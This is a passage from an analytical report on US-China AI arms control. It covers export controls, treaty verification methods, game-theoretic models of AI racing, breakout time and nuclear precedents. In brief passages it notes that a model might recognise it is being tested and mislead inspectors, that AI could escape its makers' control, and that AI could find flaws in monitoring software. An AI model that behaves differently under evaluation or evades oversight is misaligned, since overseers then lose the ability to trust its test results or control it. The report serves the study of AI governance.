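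The exemption for published work is realistic, since no licence could recall weights that are already public. But ChinaTalk points out that it rewards developers that publish before the rules become final. If the government keeps the automatic licences, it will learn more about what Chinese companies release but may not stop any of it. It would also have a procedure it could tighten later.

Both countries use export controls to protect a commercial lead as well as to prevent harm, and neither lets the other check how it applies them. These controls can restrict what crosses a border, but they don't limit what either country builds at home.

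### How long denial delays

The time between the release of a leading closed model and an open-weight model with similar abilities roughly shows how long keeping weights private can hold others back. Epoch AI, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, all measured this gap in 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months on average |
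| AISI, summer | Cyber tasks, two open models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber tasks, best open model | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against leading US models, five subject areas | About 8 months |

The lag depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best available American models in a test of designing web pages and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but government testers found it far behind on cyberattacks. The estimates start from a model's release and leave out the time a company spends using it internally first, so followers may be further behind the best existing models than the table shows.

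Export controls explain only part of the lag between Chinese and American models. They have made computing scarcer in China, but American companies were ahead before the controls began. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computing needed to match a given model falls to about a third in seven months. If it rises threefold a year, the computing needed falls to about half. A developer that starts later can therefore match a given model with fewer chips.

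Ordinary people must wait longer still before they can run such a model at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the best models. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, even with the help of spies, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if they deliver software fixes quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

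Denying others access to AI technology cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It also cannot keep a capability scarce for long while developers capable of catching up are free to build it and publish the weights. To prevent that, the United States and China would have to restrict what their own companies train and release. That would be arms control, and each country would want to know whether the other was complying.

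## How compliance could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit what their companies train, each government would want evidence that the other was complying. Gathering that evidence is called treaty verification. Some researchers also use "verification" to mean model evaluation, which is testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Either can succeed while the other fails. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could have a perfect set of tests and not know about a hidden model. Inspectors could also confirm that a company had run the required test on the right model, and still be misled if the model recognised that it was being tested.

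It also matters whether inspectors are checking companies within a state, as the IAEA does, or a rival government, as in arms control. An American regulator can learn a lot about an American developer from the billing records of the cloud company that rents it chips, because that company has little reason to lie. Chinese inspectors could not trust the same records, since the US government might have told the developer, the cloud company and the chip designer to tell the same lie. Several computer security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said they do not usually plan for such an opponent. Ansari rates billing records as a strong fit for national regulation but of little use for a treaty.

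### What each rule requires inspectors to show

A state can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it. A state that has promised not to train one has a much harder job, because it must account for all the chips that could have done the training. Baker and colleagues break this job down into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- the work that developers declare took place as they describe it;
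- that work obeys the rules;
- the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale;
- nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or many small ones working together.

Anyone trying to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors verify least thoroughly. Strong evidence for three of the claims would do little to establish compliance if nobody searched for hidden data centres.

Checking a cap on training size requires evidence for all four claims. Checking a required safety test takes less, at least for models that a company admits to having. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the inspector has to know that the tested model is the one the company trained or uses. One way to check this is to compare hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody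 can reconstruct the weights from it.

A ban on research is even harder to check. Small experiments are easy to hide, so most of the evidence would have to come from people, for example through the interviews and resident auditors that MIRI proposes.

Baker and colleagues deal only with work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is four times the largest training run that MIRI's agreement would allow. Inspectors could therefore miss some runs that MIRI wants to ban, even if all of Baker and colleagues' methods worked perfectly.

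Other agreements would be easier to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could already verify a joint project to which they all contributed chips, because the partners would see how the project used them. They expect rules on what data centres compute to become verifiable within about five years if governments make a serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about checking AI in weapons. An army could change a weapon's software after the inspection, and an inspector who examined the weapon closely enough would also learn a lot about the rest of it.

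### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups the methods by how much cooperation they need. Some work from outside a country, some require the country to let inspectors in, and others depend on special rules for chips.

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and infrared cameras can detect its waste heat, but satellites can miss a data centre that is disguised. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are working. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and a run on 100,000 modern chips would use hundreds of times as much. But a climate simulation can use as much power as an AI training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training.

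Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on following the chips, which inspectors could do with a registry and random audits like those in Belfield's plan. The IAEA's formula for sampling canisters of plutonium works here too. Suppose a cheat needs 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in about a month, and takes them from a registered world stock of 20.2 million. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing that at least one is missing, inspectors would have to check

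$$n = 20{,}200{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/1000}\right) \approx 60{,}000$$

chips. That is a lot of work but quite possible. If the cheat needed only 16 chips, the sample would have to be about 3.4 million. The calculation also assumes that every chip is in the registry, and people who bought smuggled chips would be unlikely to register them.

At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, read their identity numbers and install cameras and seals. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, checking a building's design during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room. Inspectors would have to examine the chips themselves, not just the outside of the servers, because smugglers allegedly showed auditors fake equipment.

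A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply does not establish the chip's location, because the chip or the network might be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

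### Finding out what the chips computed

Developers could show how their chips had been used by keeping a log of every program, the data it used and the results. During training, they would save a snapshot of the model's weights at regular intervals and give inspectors a hash of each one. The inspectors would later pick some intervals at random, and the developer would hand over the snapshot, code and data for each, which the inspectors would compare with the hashes. A computer that both sides trusted would then repeat that part of the training to see whether it produced the next snapshot.

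To hide a forbidden run, a company would have to fill the log with invented work. If a data centre with 100,000 chips secretly spent 1 per cent of its time on such a run, the run would reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in 29 days. If the log for those 29 days were divided into 10,000 equal segments, 100 would be false, and inspectors would have to re-run about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. That is 3 per cent of the data centre's work, so repeating it in 29 days would take 3,000 chips. The inspectors could use those chips to train a model at the limit in about ten days, so their chips would need inspection too.

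In practice, the comparison is inexact because chips that do the same calculation twice can get slightly different results, for example by adding the numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept close matches, which would give a cheat some room to invent results. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop better tests for faked records.

Equipment outside the chips could provide a separate check. Power sensors might show that the chips were working harder than the declared job required, and network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Measurement error is a problem here, as it is in a plutonium plant. At the data centre in the example, an error of 1 per cent over a month is enough to hide one complete run at MIRI's limit. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such readings with 95 per cent accuracy, but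 nobody has systematically tested it against operators who were trying to fool it.

Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler measure, restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. They could still send answers to users, but they couldn't efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Inspectors would not have to see any code. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so Ansari doubts the restriction would work for long.

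The most precise records would come from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed to help find faults, not to stop a government from falsifying them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or at least five and a half years in total. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in five and a half years.

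External devices could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months, because the devices can use older, simpler components that both sides can examine. This looks optimistic for the whole industry. According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurements might require a device for every chip, and the best network taps would need new hardware next to the chips. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much quicker to install but would make cheating easier.

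Ansari argues that none of this equipment has to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. IAEA seals work on the same principle. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but defeating it on thousands, one at a time, would be impractical. A weakness introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip from that production run would have it. AI models that are good at finding software flaws may well find some in monitoring software.

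### Employees and spies

Large projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 287 people reports it that year is 94 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent, so a cheating government would tell as few people as possible and choose them for their loyalty.

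Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting easier for employees. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. Inspectors could keep employees' names secret and pay rewards for reports. They could also interview staff who did not want to report anything and look for contradictions in their answers. Both sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect unrelated secrets.

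AI could weaken methods that rely on human witnesses, because a developer that automates its research needs fewer people. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could train this behaviour out of a model, but the people who did so would also be potential witnesses.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspections. Spies and intercepted messages could reveal a secret AI project, or show that a government had left a site out of its declaration. However, Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could track everything a rival's data centres compute. Most countries would also have to rely on American intelligence about China and Chinese intelligence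 about the United States.

### What exists already

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec assessed how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start, and worked through three of the tools as examples.

The IAEA's database of public information gets the highest rating. It collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because AI companies already publish some information about their models but could stop at any time. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the closest of the three to nuclear accounting, but it gets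 a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings reflect how easy each method would be to start using, not how well it would detect cheating. A public database would probably be the least useful of the three against a well-hidden project. It would help more in combination with other sources, and Krawec recommends that AI inspectors follow the IAEA's practice of comparing a state's reports with inspectors' measurements and information from outsiders.

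Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms that involve hardware and sorts them by readiness. The table combines some of these ratings with the assessments of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Available | Enough inspectors for frequent visits |
| Power monitoring | Available for rough checks | A reliable way to recognise AI training |
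| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start quickly | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal group |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Records of chips already sold |
| Location checks | Near-term | Keys that a government cannot extract |
| Re-running logged work | Needs research | Tests for faked records and a trusted computer |
| Network taps and sensors | Needs research | Suitable devices and ways to interpret their data |
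| Meters built into chips | Needs research | Working prototypes |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of chip meters and re-running, but not of on-site inspections, which Ansari also considers essential and which need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they studied would take years of research, but physical access can often make up for missing technology. How soon checks could begin therefore depends largely on how much access governments would allow.

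### Combining six imperfect checks

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all four claims inspectors have to check. None is reliable yet, but several can work well together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the six catches a violation half the time. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

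$$1 - 0.5^6 = \frac{63}{64} \approx 98\%$$

Now suppose that each also has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a country that is complying. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

If only one country in 20 cheated, a system like this would make about five false accusations for every true one. If inspectors instead waited for two checks to raise the alarm before accusing a country, they would catch 89 per cent of violations, and the chance of falsely accusing a compliant country would drop to about 3 per cent. A single alarm could still justify a request for an explanation or a closer look.

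These figures assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If inspectors installed their sensors, taps and chip meters only at declared sites, however, all three would miss a secret data centre. If 30 per cent of violations got around something on which all six checks depend, each check could still catch half of all violations, but together they could catch at most 70 per cent. If the six always succeeded or failed together, they would be no better than one, with a 50 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

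Approaches that rely on people can expose attempts to defeat the other approaches. A government that wanted to tamper with chips on a large scale would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could tell an inspector.

### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating usually see other sensitive information too. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about his security services and that foreign powers would use the information to attack him. In an AI data centre, inspectors might see model weights, valuable training methods or military work. Even a list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

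Arms controllers have long tried to design inspections that reveal only what is necessary. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk could X-ray part of a sealed canister to check that it did not contain a banned missile. Computers make it possible to reveal even less, because a program can examine a large amount of secret data, report a yes or no and keep nothing else.

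Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial of this idea by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties first inspected the code, which then ran on private data from more than one organisation without revealing any organisation's data to the others. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that lets a program work on data while keeping it hidden even from the owner of the computer. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models. It may not be good enough for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China.

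For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival governments would build, guard and monitor together. A developer would train its model at its own site, on equipment that produced hashes of the data. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where a program would check it against the hashes and run the inspectors' tests, and only the results would leave the building. The tests also need to be kept secret, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

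A government might also want to delay handing over data until its secrets were less valuable. But a forbidden training run may take only a month, so after a long delay inspectors might not discover the resulting model until it had been in use for some time.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Giving inspectors more access improves their evidence but exposes more secrets, while limiting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in the data they collect, but also work out unrelated secrets from it.

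Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could make them as large as they liked. This would reduce the danger of surprise, but it would not make inspection much easier, because each side would still need to know that the other had no undeclared runs.

### Lessons from nuclear testing

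In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Each government had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Inspections were also an opportunity for spying.

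They also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. The two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could face a similar choice. The largest training runs are the easiest to detect from outside, so governments might agree to limit only those and avoid the more intrusive inspections that smaller runs would require. Such an agreement would be much less useful if developers could soon get the same dangerous abilities from smaller runs, just as the nuclear powers continued to develop their weapons through underground tests.

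No set of inspections would remove all doubt. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the INF Treaty in 1988, he said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he argued that the treaty's layers of checks were good enough.

In the same year, American and Soviet scientists made progress on a dispute about underground tests by working together. A 1974 treaty limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and US officials suspected that some Soviet explosions had been larger. They could not be sure, because an explosion of a given size causes stronger tremors in some kinds of rock than in others. The Americans wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried nearby that the shock wave would crush, while the Soviets preferred seismometers.

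The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiments. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Each side could see how the other's equipment worked and compare the results. A 1990 protocol allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force that December.

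Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The trial with OpenMined and Anthropic was a start, but its participants were not rivals with a reason to deceive each other. In an AI version of the 1988 experiments, American and Chinese engineers could each train a harmless model while the other side's instruments estimated how many operations it took. They could then repeat the exercise with one team trying to hide some of the operations. Both governments would learn how large a violation they could expect to miss, without first having to accept a limit on their AI.

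## Why states would join, comply or cheat

A government would join an agreement if it expected to be better off with limits on advanced AI than without them. Good inspections cannot make it want to join. Once it had joined, it would comply for as long as cheating looked like the worse choice. Both judgements depend on how dangerous its leaders think advanced AI is and on what they expect their rival to do.

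### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models the choice facing two countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by taking less care. The winner gets a benefit $A$ and the loser a smaller benefit $B$. At equal speed each has an even chance of winning, but if only one speeds up, the other's chance drops to $x$. If either or both speed up, both countries' benefits fall by $c$, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

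A country that speeds up alone therefore raises its expected benefit by

$$g = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(A - B)$$

and pays $c$ for it. When $g$ is greater than $c$, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When $c$ is greater, a country does better to hold back, provided its rival does the same.

With the invented values $A = 10$, $B = 4$ and $x = 0.3$, $g$ is 1.2. The table shows what one country can expect to get.

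| Cost of the risk ($c$) | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4 |

At a cost of 0.3 or 1, each country races whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. At a cost of 3, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does the same, because its payoff is 7 rather than 5.2. A country that doesn't trust its rival races, for a payoff of 4 rather than 2.8. Holding back alone gives no protection in this model, because a rival that races endangers both countries.

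A state can do better by holding back even if it doesn't fully trust its rival. If the loss $c$ is 3, holding back is the better bet when the rival has at least a $g/c$, or 40 per cent, chance of holding back too. If the loss is 12, the chance need only be 10 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that the worse a race looks to both sides, the less reliable inspections have to be.

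Inspections can also help when the cost is low. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability $d$, early enough for the rival to start racing too. Cheating then stops paying once

$$d \geq 1 - \frac{c}{g}$$

which is 17 per cent for a cost of 1 and 75 per cent for a cost of 0.3. Fear of AI and good inspections can thus partly replace each other, but leaders who saw no danger at all would cheat unless detection was certain.

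*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a country that can count on its rival to pause should pause too once the probability of catastrophe exceeds $W/(W+D)$, where $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ is the harm from catastrophe. This threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if they think it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders may not weigh things this way, since a superintelligence that cured ageing could save their own lives.

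Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. Supporters of racing say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and a system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. But Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government might race anyway. If American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse their decision.

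The game ends when someone builds AGI, as Abraham and colleagues point out, so punishment is a weaker threat here than in most repeated games. In the earlier game, where $\delta$ was 0.9, the rival had six rounds to notice cheating. If each round also has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, $\delta$ falls to 0.72 and the rival has only two rounds to notice it.

### The country that is behind

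The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to be ahead. They assume that a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of it, and measure the cost of that disaster against the value of winning safely. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

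- if the disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race;
- between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to;
- above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race at the same speed. Once the disaster is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, that country will pause even if its rival races. The country behind will keep racing against a paused leader until the disaster is 3.6 times as bad, because the pause is its best chance to overtake. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at talks on AI with China in 2024, sees a similar temptation for Beijing. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he suggests that Chinese leaders may leave the United States to deal with the dangers while they spread their own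 models around the world.

In this model, a pause removes all the risk and one of the countries still wins the prize afterwards, so the pause is more attractive than a halt with no end date, such as the one MIRI proposes. Roussel and colleagues also see signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

Both models assume that the two countries agree on how dangerous AI is and on who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that they would agree, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Each government could therefore believe it was ahead.

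### What other countries would get

The first agreement could be between the United States and China alone. It would not last if developers could move elsewhere, so other countries would eventually have to join.

States that promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons were safer if their neighbours made the same promise. A neighbour's promise not to train a frontier model matters much less, since few countries could afford to train one anyway. It would matter more to a government that feared a loss of control over AI anywhere in the world. Other governments would expect something in return for making the promise themselves.

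*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that proposals for such an agency usually include sharing the benefits of advanced AI worldwide. A country that joined could receive chips, as in Belfield's plan, or computing time in data centres that inspectors already monitored. It could also use frontier models on their developers' servers without receiving the weights. But the supplier could cut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The IAEA addresses a similar risk with a reserve of low-enriched uranium, held in Kazakhstan since 2019, from which members can buy reactor fuel if their usual supplier refuses to sell for political reasons. An AI equivalent might be a set of data centres that no single government could switch off.

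Access on these terms would leave the United States and China permanently ahead. States without nuclear weapons have made the same complaint about the NPT for decades, and India refused to join partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement would look fairer if its limits also bound the two leading countries, as MIRI's proposed agreement would. Even then, they would keep their chips, their engineers and the powerful models they had already trained. They could offer other countries a vote on when to lift the limits, but they would have little reason to offer one to countries that couldn't build frontier AI themselves. The Netherlands, South Korea, Germany and Japan are in a better position to bargain, because the chip industry depends on their equipment and materials.

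### Breakout time

Even prompt detection achieves little if a state's breakout time, the time from its first violation to gaining the forbidden capability, is too short for anyone to respond.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted the country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, to be about a year. Turning natural uranium into 90 per cent enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes roughly 5,400 separative work units, a measure of enrichment effort. The deal let Iran enrich with about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so the job would have taken somewhat more than a year, or less if Iran also used the small stock of low-enriched uranium it could keep. Starting with uranium already at 60 per cent, the job would take only about 60 units, which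 the same centrifuges could do in about five days.

A paused AI programme that kept its chips would be like an enrichment plant that kept its centrifuges. Its existing models would be a little like partly enriched uranium, because developers could continue training them instead of starting again. With a million chips at the speed assumed earlier, a forbidden training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 29 days. A real programme would take longer, because its engineers would also have to reconnect the chips, run experiments and do the later stages of training.

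| | Enrichment under the 2015 deal | AI programme that keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the forbidden product | About a year | Weeks of computing, probably months in all |
| Change while the limits hold | Little, if centrifuges and stocks stay the same | Gets shorter as methods improve |
| Work left afterwards | Making the uranium into a weapon | Little, since the model can run at once |

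If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year during the pause, the 29 days would shrink to less than one day after two years. A halt that allowed research would therefore become easier to break the longer it lasted.

A short breakout time is less alarming if both rivals have one. If inspectors took 30 days to notice that one country had resumed training, and its rival took 15 days to decide to do the same, the cheat would have a 45-day lead. In the RAND model, cheating is tempting only if a lead makes victory much more likely and victory is worth a great deal. A 45-day lead in making ordinary products would hardly be worth the risk, but it could be decisive if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves in that time. Countries without large stocks of chips could not respond.

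### What has happened to nuclear cheats

In the early 2000s, after Iranian dissidents revealed secret nuclear sites, the IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council. Wasil describes how the resulting sanctions led to negotiations and then the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections and the other governments lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to give them up in negotiations have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A state considering an AI agreement would have to ask whether its rival might leave even if the state itself complied.

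North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour, but these did not stop the programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

A veto can also protect an ally. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights because it had used chemical weapons, but Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. If an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the Council could punish most countries but not the United States or China, the two that matter most, because both have vetoes.

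The nuclear powers enforce arms control between themselves by threatening to respond in kind, but that system has also weakened. New START, a US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (Albertson, 2026) calls what remained a hollow shell. *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) explains that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries lost both the limits and the information that came with the monitoring.

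President Trump called New START badly negotiated and wanted a modern replacement. The Cipher Brief's *After New START* reports that his officials insist on including China, which has refused, and that Russia would then want Britain and France included. Perry World House also blames the failure to extend the treaty on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. A two-country AI agreement could fail for similar reasons, if a third country caught up or the two quarrelled over something else. Albertson thinks the next nuclear treaty should concentrate on inspections and information exchanges rather than numerical limits.

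In May 2026 the NPT's members ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document, for the third time in a row. The chair had cut the draft down to little more than the treaty's basic principles. The treaty is still in force and its members' obligations have not changed, but the failure showed how little they could agree on.

### The case that the regime has worked

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory a few years later. The world's stockpile has fallen from 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,300. *The End of Arms Control?* (vanden Heuvel, 2026) credits this decline in large part to agreements between Washington and Moscow.

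The treaty is only one reason that few states have nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built bombs relied on American protection instead, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes in the 1970s. But inspections gave governments evidence to act on, and the treaty meant that most states had to hide any bomb programme. Enforcement can discourage many states even if it fails in several well-known cases.

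The record of nuclear non-proliferation is good evidence that imperfect enforcement can slow the spread of a technology, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence. North Korea's bombs have made the world more dangerous but have not so far caused a nuclear war, so the non-proliferation regime could survive its failure to stop them. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could kill everyone.

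### Enforcement by sabotage

Rivals might also stop each other's AI projects by force, without a treaty or the Security Council. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They reason that a state is in danger whenever a rival gets close to superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of the system, which would threaten everybody, or keep control and dominate everybody else. The threatened state would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, for example with a cyberattack on the training run or, as a last resort, a missile attack on the data centre. Governments that expected this would not try to build superintelligence first.

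Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence because the saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, and so has to know how far it has got. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it doesn't need to know when its enemy is preparing one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what else the sabotage threat requires, including clear red lines that others can monitor and a credible ability and will to attack. The developer's security would also have to be strong enough to keep private groups from stealing the model but weak enough for a rival government to watch the project and damage it. A government that takes the threat seriously has a strong reason to improve its security until rivals can no longer do this.

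Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and there may always be some who don't. They say cyberattacks might also do too little damage, leaving the attacker to choose between giving up and escalating, possibly to nuclear war. They concede that an unrestrained race would increase the risk of escalation too. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a government might gamble on a limited strike against data centres, hoping its rival would not start a full-scale war over them.

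States have sabotaged nuclear programmes before, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme. An AI developer could recover faster if it had saved copies of the partly trained weights somewhere the attacker didn't know about.

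A threat of sabotage might make governments more willing to negotiate, since an agreement would spare both sides that threat. But sabotage would require much of the same information that inspectors would provide, and the first serious attack would probably end the inspections.

### Why American and Chinese leaders hesitate

In 2026 the founders of Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risk, interviewed leading arms control negotiators about an AI treaty with China. They concluded that it would not happen as things stood. On the podcast Doom Debates, co-founder Jeremie Harris attributed this to the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate and to the fact that nobody can yet verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence. Harris expects politics to change only after an AI disaster that kills many people, such as a month-long power failure, when Trump and Xi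 would negotiate directly. He wants the tools for enforcing a deal to be ready by then.

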